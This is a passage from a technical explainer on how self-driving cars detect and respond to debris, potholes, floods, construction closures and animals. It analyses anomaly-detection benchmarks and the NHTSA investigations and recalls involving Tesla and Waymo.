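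The nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare. NHTSA also believes that gaps in the company's data may have led to under-reporting. In March 2026 the agency raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The public can check little of this, because nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file are blacked out or consist of Tesla's requests to black them out, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. One document that Tesla gave the agency is titled "Radar Saves Us", but its contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the title could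 be literal, ironic or about one narrow case.

Waymo's long record without a driver doesn't settle the dispute either, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in their maps, their software and the places where they drive. A fair test would hold these constant. Engineers would record the same approaches to a hazard with every sensor, train one detector on all the data and another on the camera images alone, and compare their misses by distance and weather. *CLOCs-R* tests radar this way, against a lidar-only detector and a camera-and-lidar detector trained on the same data. Neither Tesla nor Waymo has published such a comparison for debris on a wet road at night.

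On the available evidence, Waymo has the stronger case for a driverless car that must keep its speed in glare or fog. A camera-only car could still be safe, but it would have to drive more slowly and stop more often. If fog shortens its reliable detection distance to 60 m, the wet-road formula gives a maximum speed of about 45 mph, and at 30 m about 30 mph. The car would also have to recognise that its detection distance had fallen, which FSD failed to do in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

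## Debris and other objects the software was not trained on

A self-driving car may hit a ladder in the road even if the ladder returns dozens of lidar points and fills hundreds of camera pixels. In that case the sensors have worked and the perception software has failed, possibly because its training data contained no ladders.

### Why a fixed list of classes misses a mattress

Engineers usually train perception on a fixed list of classes. Cityscapes, a set of labelled street images that many researchers use for training, has 19, including road, car and pedestrian. A segmentation network assigns one class to every pixel or lidar point. It first computes a number z for each class, called a logit, and then converts the K logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

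p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network cannot output "none of these". They depend only on the differences between the logits. Suppose ordinary asphalt gets a logit of 9 for road and 5 for each of the other 18 classes, while a mattress, which resembles none of the classes, gets 1 for road and −3 for each of the others. The network assigns road a probability of 75% in both cases.

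A network that draws boxes around objects fails in another way. It detects only the classes it was trained on and treats everything else as background, so it draws no box around the mattress.

Researchers have recorded such errors on real roads. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show an armchair in the lane that a lidar network labelled as road. They attribute such errors partly to the training data, in which most points come from road and buildings, so networks favour those classes. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) describe a network that labelled a chair as "other-vehicle" with high certainty. This is less dangerous than labelling it as road, because a car also brakes for a stationary vehicle, although it might then wait for the chair to move.

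### Finding an object without knowing its class

Anomaly segmentation keeps the list of classes but adds a score for how unfamiliar each pixel is. The simplest useful score is the largest logit, which is 9 for the asphalt described above and 1 for the mattress. A threshold between these values separates the two, even though their softmax probabilities are the same.

Newer methods estimate how common a pixel's features were in the training data. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses large pretrained networks to describe each patch of the image as a list of numbers. It then estimates how likely that list would be for each known class and adds up the results, weighted by how common each class is. A low total means the patch is unfamiliar and gives it a high anomaly score. Because this scores every patch separately, a second program, SAM3, outlines whole objects, and the method averages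 the scores within each outline. SAM3 also searches for road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky by name, and the method sets the anomaly score in those areas to the lowest value in the image. This removes false alarms such as a drawing on the asphalt, but it would also erase an obstacle that SAM3 wrongly labeled as road. The process takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 65 mph travels 224 m in that time.

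A network can also learn to detect unknown objects from artificial examples. Li and colleagues raised random patches of road in their lidar scans into smooth bumps and labelled the bumps as unknown. Training on the bumps alone gave an average precision of 67 out of 100, compared with 2 when they trained only on real objects outside the class list, such as rubbish bins and parking meters. Those real objects come in few shapes, and the network apparently learned the shapes instead of learning to detect anything that stands on the road.

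Occupancy prediction estimates which parts of the car's surroundings are filled, without having to identify what fills them. The software divides the space into small cubes, called voxels, and a network estimates the probability that each one contains something. The planner can then avoid a mattress or a parked car in the lane even if the software can't classify it. Voxel size limits the method. If voxels are 40 cm high, an object 15 cm high can share one with the road surface, so that voxel is filled whether or not the object is there. Voxels of 5 cm would separate the object from the road, but covering the same space would take 512 times as many. The network also learns from examples which voxels are usually full, so it can still make mistakes with unfamiliar shapes. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) points out that a score for each lidar point is tied to a real measurement, unlike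 a score for each voxel.

Lidar clustering needs no training. The software fits a surface to the points that seem to lie on the road, removes them, groups the remaining points by the distance between them, and reports every group above a minimum size as an obstacle. Schäfer and Cichon chose this approach for their locomotive because they consider machine-learned classification not yet ready for licensing. It works well for large objects such as a sofa, but badly for low ones such as a tyre tread. If the fitted surface is tilted by 0.1 degrees, it is 21 cm too high or too low at 120 m, and a 15 cm object can be removed along with the road. Nekrasov and colleagues report that ground-removal methods are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects.

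Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so driving software can use them to compare part of a camera image with phrases such as "ladder" or "plastic bag". This allows it to name objects that never appeared in any driving data. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added features from such a model to an existing anomaly detector and raised its average precision on one public test from 46.0 to 69.5. But someone has to choose the phrases, and Delić and colleagues criticise an earlier method of this kind for relying on a handwritten dictionary of concepts, which is longer than the list of objects in the training data but still fixed.

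Knowing what an object is helps most after the car has detected it, when the software has to choose between braking and driving on. Developers have good reason to use both a geometric check and a learned score to detect objects. A gap in the training data cannot disable the geometric check, while the learned score is better at detecting low objects that the geometric check fails to distinguish from the road.

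### What the public tests contain

Researchers compare these methods on shared sets of images and lidar scans. The sizes of the older sets in this table come from Nekrasov and colleagues.

| Test | Contents | Where the unusual objects come from |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | 1,068 stereo images | Placed on five streets |
| Fishyscapes | 275 test images from Lost and Found, and 1,000 altered Cityscapes images | Real in the first set, pasted in by computer in the second |
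| SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) | 100 images of anomalies anywhere in the scene, and 382 of obstacles on the road | Found on the internet, and placed on nine streets |
| CODA (2022) | 1,500 scenes in its first version, with boxes around objects | Picked from existing driving data |
| STU (2025) | 8,022 test scans from a 128-beam lidar, with images from eight cameras | Nearly all placed on the road |
| DriveOSS (2026) | 12,661 lidar scans with images from six cameras | Placed on or beside the road, or met while driving |

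CODA differs slightly from the others in that it tests rare objects more than unknown ones. Its objects include traffic cones and barriers, which may have been in a network's training data.

Most of the tests use average precision (AP) and FPR95. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unusual object, and recall is the share of the unusual object's pixels that the software flags. AP is the average precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 100. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones.

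Scores on camera images have risen close to the maximum. In the comparison in *OoDDINO* (2025), a softmax method from 2017 has an AP of 40.3 on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, while OoDDINO reaches 93.1. On the obstacle images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, SAFe has an AP of 95.5 and an FPR95 of 0.04%. That track is narrower than a real drive because it scores only the road area of each image, as *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains.

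Results are much worse when the training images come from a different source than the test images. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISSU, a test with its own training images, so that researchers can measure this effect. In figures that Delić and colleagues collected, a method called RbA wrongly flags 3.9% of normal pixels on one part of ISSU after training on matching images, but 80.7% after training on Cityscapes. A developer who expands to a new city or fits a new camera therefore cannot assume that the old score still holds.

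Lidar methods started with much lower scores. The best method that Nekrasov and colleagues tried on STU had an AP of 5.2, and within a year Li and colleagues had reached 61.3. Zhang and colleagues later reported only 35.7 on the validation scans, where the method of Li and colleagues reaches 74.2. In the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, an average scan has nearly 100,000 points, of which about 45 are on unusual objects. To catch 95% of those, their software also flags about 10,500 normal points per scan. A planner can't brake for all of these, so another program has to filter them.

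### What a pixel score leaves out

A score that counts pixels or points can rise a long way without the car finding any more objects. STU therefore also counts an object as found if the software's outline overlaps the true one by at least half. By that count, the simple largest-logit score and the method of Li and colleagues each found 26% of the objects in the test, although the latter's AP was 64 times higher. The gain came from fewer false alarms, as the published figures imply about 2,300 false objects for every 100 real ones with the simple score and about 38 with the new method. The overlap rule is strict, since a car would also brake for a chair whose outline was half wrong, so the share of usable detections is probably higher than 26%.

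The same gap exists for cameras. *OoDIS* (2024) argues that a score for each pixel does not give enough information for tracking or navigation, so it relabelled the SegmentMeIfYouCan images object by object. When SAFe has to separate and outline each object, its AP on the obstacle images falls from 95.5 to 41.7.

Pixel scores also give the most weight to detections at close range, which matter least. A box 10 m ahead covers 144 times as many pixels as the same box at 120 m, so a test that pools all pixels can give a high score to software that finds the box only when the car can no longer stop. STU's count of whole objects avoids part of this problem, because a distant object counts as much as a near one if it has at least five lidar points. But STU doesn't score objects beyond 50 m, and the car that recorded the staged scenes drove at no more than 50 km/h, so the results are not evidence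 about stopping from motorway speed.

False alarms have a similar problem. If an image contains a million road pixels, an FPR95 of 0.04% allows 400 wrong ones. These would do no harm scattered along the kerb, but a 20-by-20 block of them in the lane would look like an obstacle. FPR95 also uses the correct labels to choose the threshold, whereas a developer has to set it before the car meets the object. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) corrects this in one of its tasks by setting the threshold on one group of scenes and keeping it for another. Its dataset also adds ladders, foam blocks and wooden boards at night and in rain and snow, which STU lacks. However, each of those three conditions has only two test scenes, too few to compare night with day reliably.

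All of these tests use recordings, in which the car's path is already fixed, so they cannot show whether the software would have detected an object early enough for the car to react, or how the planner would have responded.

### Brake, change lane, straddle or drive over

Once the car has found an object in its lane, the planner has several options, and each needs different information.

Braking requires the least knowledge of what the object is, because it works for any object that the car detects in time. If the car detects the object too late to stop, braking still reduces the speed of the impact. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a car at 65 mph on a wet road that detects an object at 60 m will hit it at about 49 mph, with 43% less kinetic energy than at 65 mph. The main danger of braking is a rear-end collision.

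Changing lanes can take less distance than stopping. A car that moves 3.5 m sideways, with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² for the first half of the move and an equal deceleration for the second, needs about 2.6 seconds. At 65 mph that is 77 m, or 91 m with a half-second delay, compared with 120 m for a full stop. But the next lane must be empty, with no faster car about to reach the space, and a sharper move on a wet road can make the car skid.

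Straddling an object means letting it pass between the wheels. Moving half a metre sideways to line up takes only about a second. The object must be narrower than the gap between the tyres, roughly 1.3 m, and lower than the underside of the car, which is often about 15 cm above the road and lower still when braking pushes the nose down. The planner therefore needs the object's height to within a few centimetres. It must also predict whether the object will stay flat, because the air under the car or the tyre of the car ahead can flip a loose board upright.

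A self-driving car can drive over a sheet of newspaper but should not drive over a plank with nails in it. Of the car's options, driving over an object depends most on knowing what the object is and does the most harm if the software misidentifies it.

When the car detects something early, it can ease off the accelerator, which has almost no downside, and use the extra seconds to take more images before deciding whether to brake hard.

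### A plastic bag and a tyre tread

An anomaly detector that scores objects by how unfamiliar they look will probably rank an empty plastic bag drifting across the lane above a strip of truck tyre tread, although the tread is more dangerous. The bag may stand 40 cm high and is bright against the asphalt, so it covers more pixels and stands out more than the tread, which is dark and low. The car can drive through the bag without damage, but the tread can weigh several kilograms and contain steel wire, and hitting it can tear off a bumper or break a brake line.

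Movement helps the software tell an empty bag from a piece of tire tread, because the bag changes shape from one image to the next and moves with the wind, while a tread that has come to rest does neither. The software has little evidence for identifying a crumpled bag that is lying still. A bag filled with cement can also look much like one filled with air, so a car trained to ignore bags will sometimes ignore a heavy one.

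The developer has to set a threshold above which the car brakes hard. The next table uses invented numbers for a million miles of driving, during which the car meets 100 dangerous objects in its lane. Each one it fails to brake for costs $2,000 on average, because most do little damage and a few cause serious injuries. A needless hard stop costs $1 on an empty road. In ordinary traffic it costs $20, because one stop in 1,000 causes a $20,000 rear-end crash. With another car close behind, it costs $400, because one stop in 50 causes such a crash.

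| Threshold | Dangerous objects missed | Needless hard stops | Total cost, nobody behind | Total cost, ordinary traffic | Total cost, car close behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $42,000 | $802,000 |
| Medium | 5 | 200 | $10,200 | $14,000 | $90,000 |
| High | 30 | 10 | $60,010 | $60,200 | $64,000 |

The cheapest threshold is low on an empty road, medium in ordinary traffic and high with a car close behind, so any single setting is wrong much of the time. A planner can instead work out the choice for each object. If P is the probability that the object is dangerous, M the cost of hitting a dangerous one and B the cost of braking, it should brake when

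P × M > B

In the example, the car should brake when the probability that an object is dangerous exceeds 0.05% on an empty road, 1% in ordinary traffic and 20% with a car close behind. This rule requires a true probability, but an anomaly score only ranks objects. To convert scores into probabilities, engineers must count how often objects with a given score turned out to be dangerous, which takes many examples of debris.

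The sums also don't show who is at risk. With a high threshold, the passengers and anyone hit by flying debris take most of the risk, while a low threshold shifts it to the people travelling behind the car, who may include a motorcyclist. A developer should therefore report missed objects and needless stops separately, even if it uses a single total to tune the software.

### Waymo's collisions with gates and chains

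A car can also hit an ordinary object that its software handles badly. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the driving software in 1,212 robotaxis after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, in which nobody was hurt.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, describes the defect in half a sentence, attributing the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or the way the system responded to the detection. This description covers both perception and planning, and the report lists the cause as not reported.

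Geometry may explain why such barriers are hard to detect, although Waymo has not confirmed this. At 20 m, the scan lines of the example lidar in the previous section are 11 cm apart, so a chain stretched across a driveway can hang between two of them. Most of a wire gate is empty space, and laser pulses that pass through it reflect off the road beyond. A clustering program may receive only a few scattered points from the barrier, too few to count as an object, while the road beyond looks clear. The public tests mostly use objects that stand or lie on the road, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a system can detect a chain hanging above it.

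NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo on 13 May 2024, after 22 incident reports, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. Ten days later, it asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022. Waymo says it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes and was working on updates. It later told the agency about nine more collisions. At least some of the cars therefore kept hitting barriers after the company knew of the weakness. Outsiders cannot calculate the collision rate because the filing does not include mileage.

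Waymo released the repair as a software update on 7 November 2024, and it reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 1 May 2025, so the recall was a formal report of a repair already made, and no car had to visit a workshop. According to the filing, the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but the filing includes no figure and no description of a test. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the update, and the filing does not include the software version that car was running.

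## Potholes, flooded roads and closed lanes

Gates, chains and debris rise above the road, so they can appear in at least some camera pixels or reflect some laser pulses. A pothole is a gap in the road, and it appears much smaller than a box of the same length to a sensor looking along the road.

### Why a hole is harder to see than a box

A sensor at height h looks down at the near edge of a hole, at distance d, at an angle of about h/d. The far edge is a length L further away, at an angle of h/(d + L). In radians, the hole spans the difference:

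h/d − h/(d + L) ≈ hL/d²

When the distance doubles, an upright object looks half as tall, but a hole in the road looks only a quarter as tall. Seen from 1.5 m above the road, a hole half a metre long spans about 0.11 degrees vertically at 20 m and 0.027 degrees at 40 m, where it looks no taller than an object 2 cm high. At 40 m, the hole covers three or four rows of pixels in the telephoto camera described earlier, which has 128 pixels per degree, and less than one row in the wide camera.

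Lidar scan lines also land farther apart on the road as distance increases. The example lidar is mounted 2.18 m above the road and its lines are 0.32 degrees apart, so at 20 m the gaps between them are about a metre. At least one line is certain to reach a half-metre hole within 14 m, but a hole farther away can fall between two lines.

Depth is even harder to measure, because the hole's near edge blocks the view. For a sensor at height h and distance d from a hole of length L, a line of sight that just clears the near edge drops by only hL/d before it meets the far wall. From 20 m, the camera sees the top 4 cm of that wall, whether the hole is 5 cm or 50 cm deep. The bottom of a steep-sided hole 10 cm deep comes into view only at 7.5 m, which a car at 25 mph covers in two-thirds of a second. Mounting the sensor higher helps, unlike adding pixels, but even the roof lidar has to come within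 11 m to see the bottom.

Water hides what little the sensors can detect of a pothole. At a low angle, a puddle reflects the sky, and most of the lidar's laser light bounces away from the car. The lidar may record no points there, or false points below the road if a pulse bounces off the water to a building and back. Either pattern suggests water, but neither shows whether it is 1 cm or 30 cm deep.

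### Four ways to find a pothole

The cheapest way to detect road damage is to train a network on photographs of it. One of the largest public collections is *RDD2022* (Arya, Maeda and colleagues, 2022), which has 47,420 images from six countries, with labels for potholes and three kinds of crack. In a competition on these images, the best entry reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 76% across all four kinds of damage. Road authorities can use such a system to plan repairs, but the score is weak evidence that it would work well in a self-driving car. Some of the images come from drones, the labels do not include depth, and the score does not account for how far away the damage was. A network may also mistake a tar patch or a shadow for a hole.

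Stereo cameras and lidar measure the shape of the surface instead. Stereo software finds the same point in two images and uses the shift between them to calculate its distance. The error in the distance Z is about Z²δ/(fB), where δ is the matching error in pixels, f the focal length in pixels and B the gap between the cameras. With the wide lens, cameras 30 cm apart and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance is wrong by about 30 cm at 20 m. Because the line of sight is almost level, the resulting error in the surface's height is only about 2 cm, but this is still half of the 4 cm of wall that the camera can see.

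Results at close range are good. *RoadBEV* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the height of each small square of road. It uses about 16,000 stereo pairs that the same group recorded, with lidar measurements for comparison. The average height error was 0.5 cm with two cameras and 1.8 cm with one. But the method covers only the road about 2 to 7 m ahead. That is enough for a car to adjust its suspension or release the brakes, and at walking pace it can still steer around a hole, but at 45 mph it reaches a hole 7 m ahead in about a third of a second.

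A car can also detect a pothole by driving through it. Accelerometers record the jolt, and wheel-speed sensors record a brief change in rotation. In *The Pothole Patrol*, Eriksson, Girod and colleagues (2008) fitted seven taxis in the Boston area with accelerometers and GPS. Their software wrongly reported a pothole on fewer than 0.2% of good road segments. After the software grouped reports from the same place, more than 90% of the locations the researchers inspected needed repair. The method works in the dark and when water covers the hole, and it measures the hole's effect on the car. But it misses any hole that the wheels don't touch.

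If cars share these reports through a map, every car after the first can slow down long before its own cameras could find the hole. The position must be accurate to a few tens of centimetres, since an error of 3 m can put the hole in the wrong lane. The map also goes out of date. If a fleet drives a lane once every six hours, a new hole will go unreported for three hours on average, and cars may avoid a repaired one for weeks unless they also report smooth crossings. A self-driving car should therefore use the map only to supplement its own sensors.

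### When a hole is dangerous

A detector that finds every pothole would still be a nuisance if the car braked for all of them. The length of a hole limits the damage as much as its depth does. A rigid wheel of radius R that rolls slowly over a gap of length L can sink by at most

R − √(R² − L²/4)

A wheel with a radius of 35 cm can drop at most 1.5 cm into a hole 20 cm long and 10.5 cm into one 50 cm long. The car can ignore the shorter hole however deep it is, provided no cyclist or motorcyclist is likely to swerve around it. A faster wheel has less time to drop but strikes the far edge harder, so engineers have to measure the damage for each car model, tyre and speed.

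A requirement could combine these quantities as follows (the numbers are invented). On a dry road in daylight, at up to 25 mph, the car must report at least 95% of holes that are at least 50 cm long, 30 cm wide and 8 cm deep before it comes within 25 m of them. It must then keep its tyres out of the hole or cross it at no more than 10 mph. It may slow down for a harmless patch or shadow at most once in 100 miles. Under a second requirement, the car would have to stop completely for a collapsed road or an open trench.

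The car's sensors can't measure the hole's 8 cm depth from 25 m away, although the test team can measure it with a ruler. The software therefore has to treat any hole of that length and width as deep until the car gets closer or a map supplies the depth. It has to treat a puddle of that size the same way. The car will sometimes slow needlessly as a result, so the limit on needless slowing has to be much looser than the limit on hard braking.

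### Slowing down, steering around or driving through

The next table shows how far ahead the car must detect the hole. It assumes a delay of half a second, gentle braking at 3 m/s², and about a second to move half a metre sideways.

| Speed | To slow to 10 mph | Angle of a half-metre hole there | To move half a metre sideways | Angle there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 23 m | 0.08° | 17 m | 0.15° |
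| 45 mph | 74 m | 0.008° | 30 m | 0.05° |
| 65 mph | 152 m | 0.002° | 44 m | 0.02° |

At 45 mph, the hole is one pixel high in the telephoto image when the car has to begin slowing down, and six pixels high at the last point where a small sideways move would still work. On fast roads, a car without a map will usually find potholes too late to slow down gently, so moving sideways within the lane is more realistic.

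The car can also drive with its wheels on either side of the hole. Unlike debris, a hole can't hit the underside of the car, so its depth doesn't matter as long as the tyres on both sides stay on firm road. If the hole is wider than the gap between the tyres, the car may have to leave its lane, which is far more dangerous than damaging a wheel if there is a cyclist alongside or a car coming the other way.

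The car should often drive through a shallow hole, and sometimes through a deep one if traffic is close behind. The planner should then brake before the hole and release the brakes at its edge, because braking presses the front of the car down and leaves the suspension less room to absorb the blow. The rule from the previous section, to brake when the probability of danger times the harm from an impact exceeds the harm from braking, also applies. A typical impact ruins only a tyre, so it will rarely justify a hard stop.

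### The flood recall of spring 2026

Deep water calls for a different response, because a car that enters it can lose contact with the road. A 2,200 kg car that covers 9 m² of road floats when the water is about 24 cm above its underside, or roughly 40 cm above the road, if little water leaks in. A current can carry the car away in shallower water.

Still water has a level surface, so a car with a detailed map of road heights can estimate the water's depth. It finds the point where the water meets dry road, looks up the road's height there, and subtracts the road's height further in. If the edge is at 12.0 m and the road dips to 11.5 m, the water is half a metre deep. The method fails if the water has washed the road away, and it can be inaccurate if a fast current tilts the surface.

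On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The report does not name the city, but the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the event in San Antonio. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), citing the San Antonio Express-News, reports that floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April.

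Waymo's safety board decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 cars with the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to the filing, the defect is that a car "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when it detects a lane that may be impassable.

The perception software had therefore done its main job, and the error came later. The cause field in the filing is blank. The planner may have treated water as a reason to slow down, which is right for a puddle but wrong for a flood. Driving slowly doesn't keep a car from floating, so a car that can't determine how deep the water is has to stop before the edge.

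On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to further restrict when and where its cars could drive, making them less likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This narrowed the operational design domain but left the problem of how the software responds to water unresolved. Weather rules also can't account for flooding from a burst water main. NHTSA's 11 May letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), described the final remedy as still under development and required an amended report.

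It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished that remedy. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions a software update after the recall, but that may mean the April restrictions. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned only tighter weather limits and software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on.

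A Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after the recall, according to Engadget, and the company paused service there. In early May, another car in Austin made the opposite mistake, stalling at water on North Lamar Boulevard while, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today, human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty.

Stopped self-driving cars caused wider disruption during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November. The mayor counted at least five Waymos immobile on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects local accounts. One car stopped in one of the few passable lanes of Oak Street, so other drivers steered into deeper water to get past. Another pulled over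 about ten times in an hour and a half. Remote staff needed half an hour to move a third car into the right-hand lane.

The storm suggests that the cars still couldn't reliably tell passable from impassable water or find a safe place to wait. It doesn't prove that the April restrictions failed, because these were city streets and the recall concerned faster roads. Waymo halted service that day and suspended it before the next storm, from 4 a.m. on 23 November. Suspending service in advance is a sensible precaution for a taxi company, which can keep its cars off the road, but it doesn't show that the cars can handle a flood that nobody forecast.

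### Closed ramps and construction zones

A closed lane may have an undamaged surface, so the software has to recognize the closure from cones, signs and parked trucks and apply it to the whole stretch of road. A planner that treats cones only as objects to avoid may steer between two of them into the closed area.

Waymo's second recall of 2026 for a road that its cars should not have entered involved this kind of error. It covered 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in two groups:

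- In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April did not recognise signs that closed freeway ramps, and drove past them into planned construction zones.
- In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

In the Phoenix group, the fault was in recognition. For the Bay Area, Waymo says in the filing that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that misses the zone needs better perception, while one that recognises it but enters to avoid another hazard needs a planner with different priorities. The filing does not include the number of cars with each fault.

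Waymo says its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, 13 events between 11 April and 18 May would be about one in 29,000. But the company's figure is not limited to freeways, where an error is most dangerous, and the 13 exclude the "other events" mentioned in the filing. Twelve of the 13 happened on just two days, which suggests that a closure that causes an error in one car can cause errors in others with the same software. Human drivers also make mistakes at confusing closures, but their driving habits differ.

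Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made the car slow down when it might already be inside a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more remote assistance. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. According to the filing, freeway driving first resumed on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

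Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about a later recall filing, lists eight entries between 1 October and 6 November into lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates an entry by three cars on US 101 near Burlingame to 5 November, so either one of the dates is wrong or there were two similar events.

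On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. The department said the new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in every state. On 19 November it filed a new recall, which covers 4,488 cars according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The remedy was still in development when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the filing.

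There were 13 listed events in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn. The June update did not solve the problem, and outsiders can't tell whether it reduced the rate without the freeway mileage for each period.

### Testing the decision as well as the detection

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a collision in May. The car had recognised a police officer's hand signal and stopped, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, according to Tiền Phong. The software did not keep following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November.

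In a similar incident in 2025, a self-driving car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

The car would have passed a detection-only test in the flood and at the junction. The probability of a safe response is roughly the probability of detecting the hazard multiplied by the probability of responding correctly after detecting it. In a hypothetical example where these are 99% and 90%, the car responds safely 89.1% of the time. Raising detection to 99.9% improves the total only to 89.9%, while raising correct responses to 99% instead improves it to 98%.

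For each failed run, testers therefore need to record whether the car failed to detect the hazard, misinterpreted it, chose the wrong action or abandoned the right one before the danger had passed. For a flooded road, they also have to base the pass mark on the car's final position, so a car that detects the water at 100 m and slows to 10 mph still fails if it drives in.

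## Animals on the road

An animal standing beside the road can be in the lane a second later, so the car has to predict its movement as well as detect it. A deer on a fast road may be visible from far away, but a dog that runs out between parked cars may appear only a few metres ahead, and a cat under a stationary car may not be visible at all.

### Deer and moose on fast roads

Sensors can resolve a deer fairly easily. At 120 m, the stopping distance from 65 mph on a wet road, a deer one metre tall spans about 0.48 degrees, nearly seven times as much as the 15 cm object in the earlier examples. In a typical thermal image it would be about ten pixels high. But most animal crashes happen in poor light, and the deer may be on the verge, half hidden by grass. Software that looks for obstacles only on the road surface will not detect the deer until it jumps onto the road, so the perception system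 has to cover the verge too.

*Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025), a review of research on animals and self-driving vehicles, describes two videos of collisions in which Tesla's FSD did not detect stationary deer at night. In some cases the car's display showed a deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. Two videos are too few to estimate a failure rate. Showing the wrong symbol does no harm if the car brakes anyway, but a wrong classification matters if the software uses it to predict movement, because deer do not wait at the roadside for a gap in the traffic as pedestrians usually do.

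Suppose a deer stands 3 m from the lane and a car approaches at 55 mph from 100 m away. The car will arrive in about four seconds, but a deer that bolts at 10 m/s needs only about a third of a second to reach the lane and another third to cross it. Software that only extends an object's present motion will treat the standing deer as harmless until it moves. Better software assigns a probability to each of several possible paths. It also allows for a second deer behind the first.

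When a deer is on the verge, it makes more sense for the planner to slow the car early and gently than to keep clear of every place the deer could reach. Keeping clear of all those places would mean slowing almost to a stop for each deer, which is dangerous on a fast road. Slowing from 55 to 40 mph removes 47% of the car's kinetic energy and shortens its stopping distance on a dry road from 63 to 36 m.

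If the deer then jumps into the road, the car should usually brake hard and stay in its lane, because braking helps whichever way the deer runs. The lane change described in the section on debris takes about 2.6 seconds, and a running deer covers 26 m in that time. The car would be steering around a place the deer had already left, perhaps towards the deer itself. Changing lanes could also put the car in front of an oncoming truck, which is far worse than hitting a deer.

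Steering around an animal is reasonable when it is standing still, the next lane is empty and there is room for an ordinary lane change. A self-driving car can judge this better than a startled human because it constantly monitors the next lane. Steering is easier to justify for a moose, which weighs several hundred kilograms and is tall enough for its body to come through the windscreen. Drivers in Sweden hit about 20 moose a day, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017), and these collisions led Volvo to develop a system for detecting large animals.

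### Volvo's trouble with kangaroos

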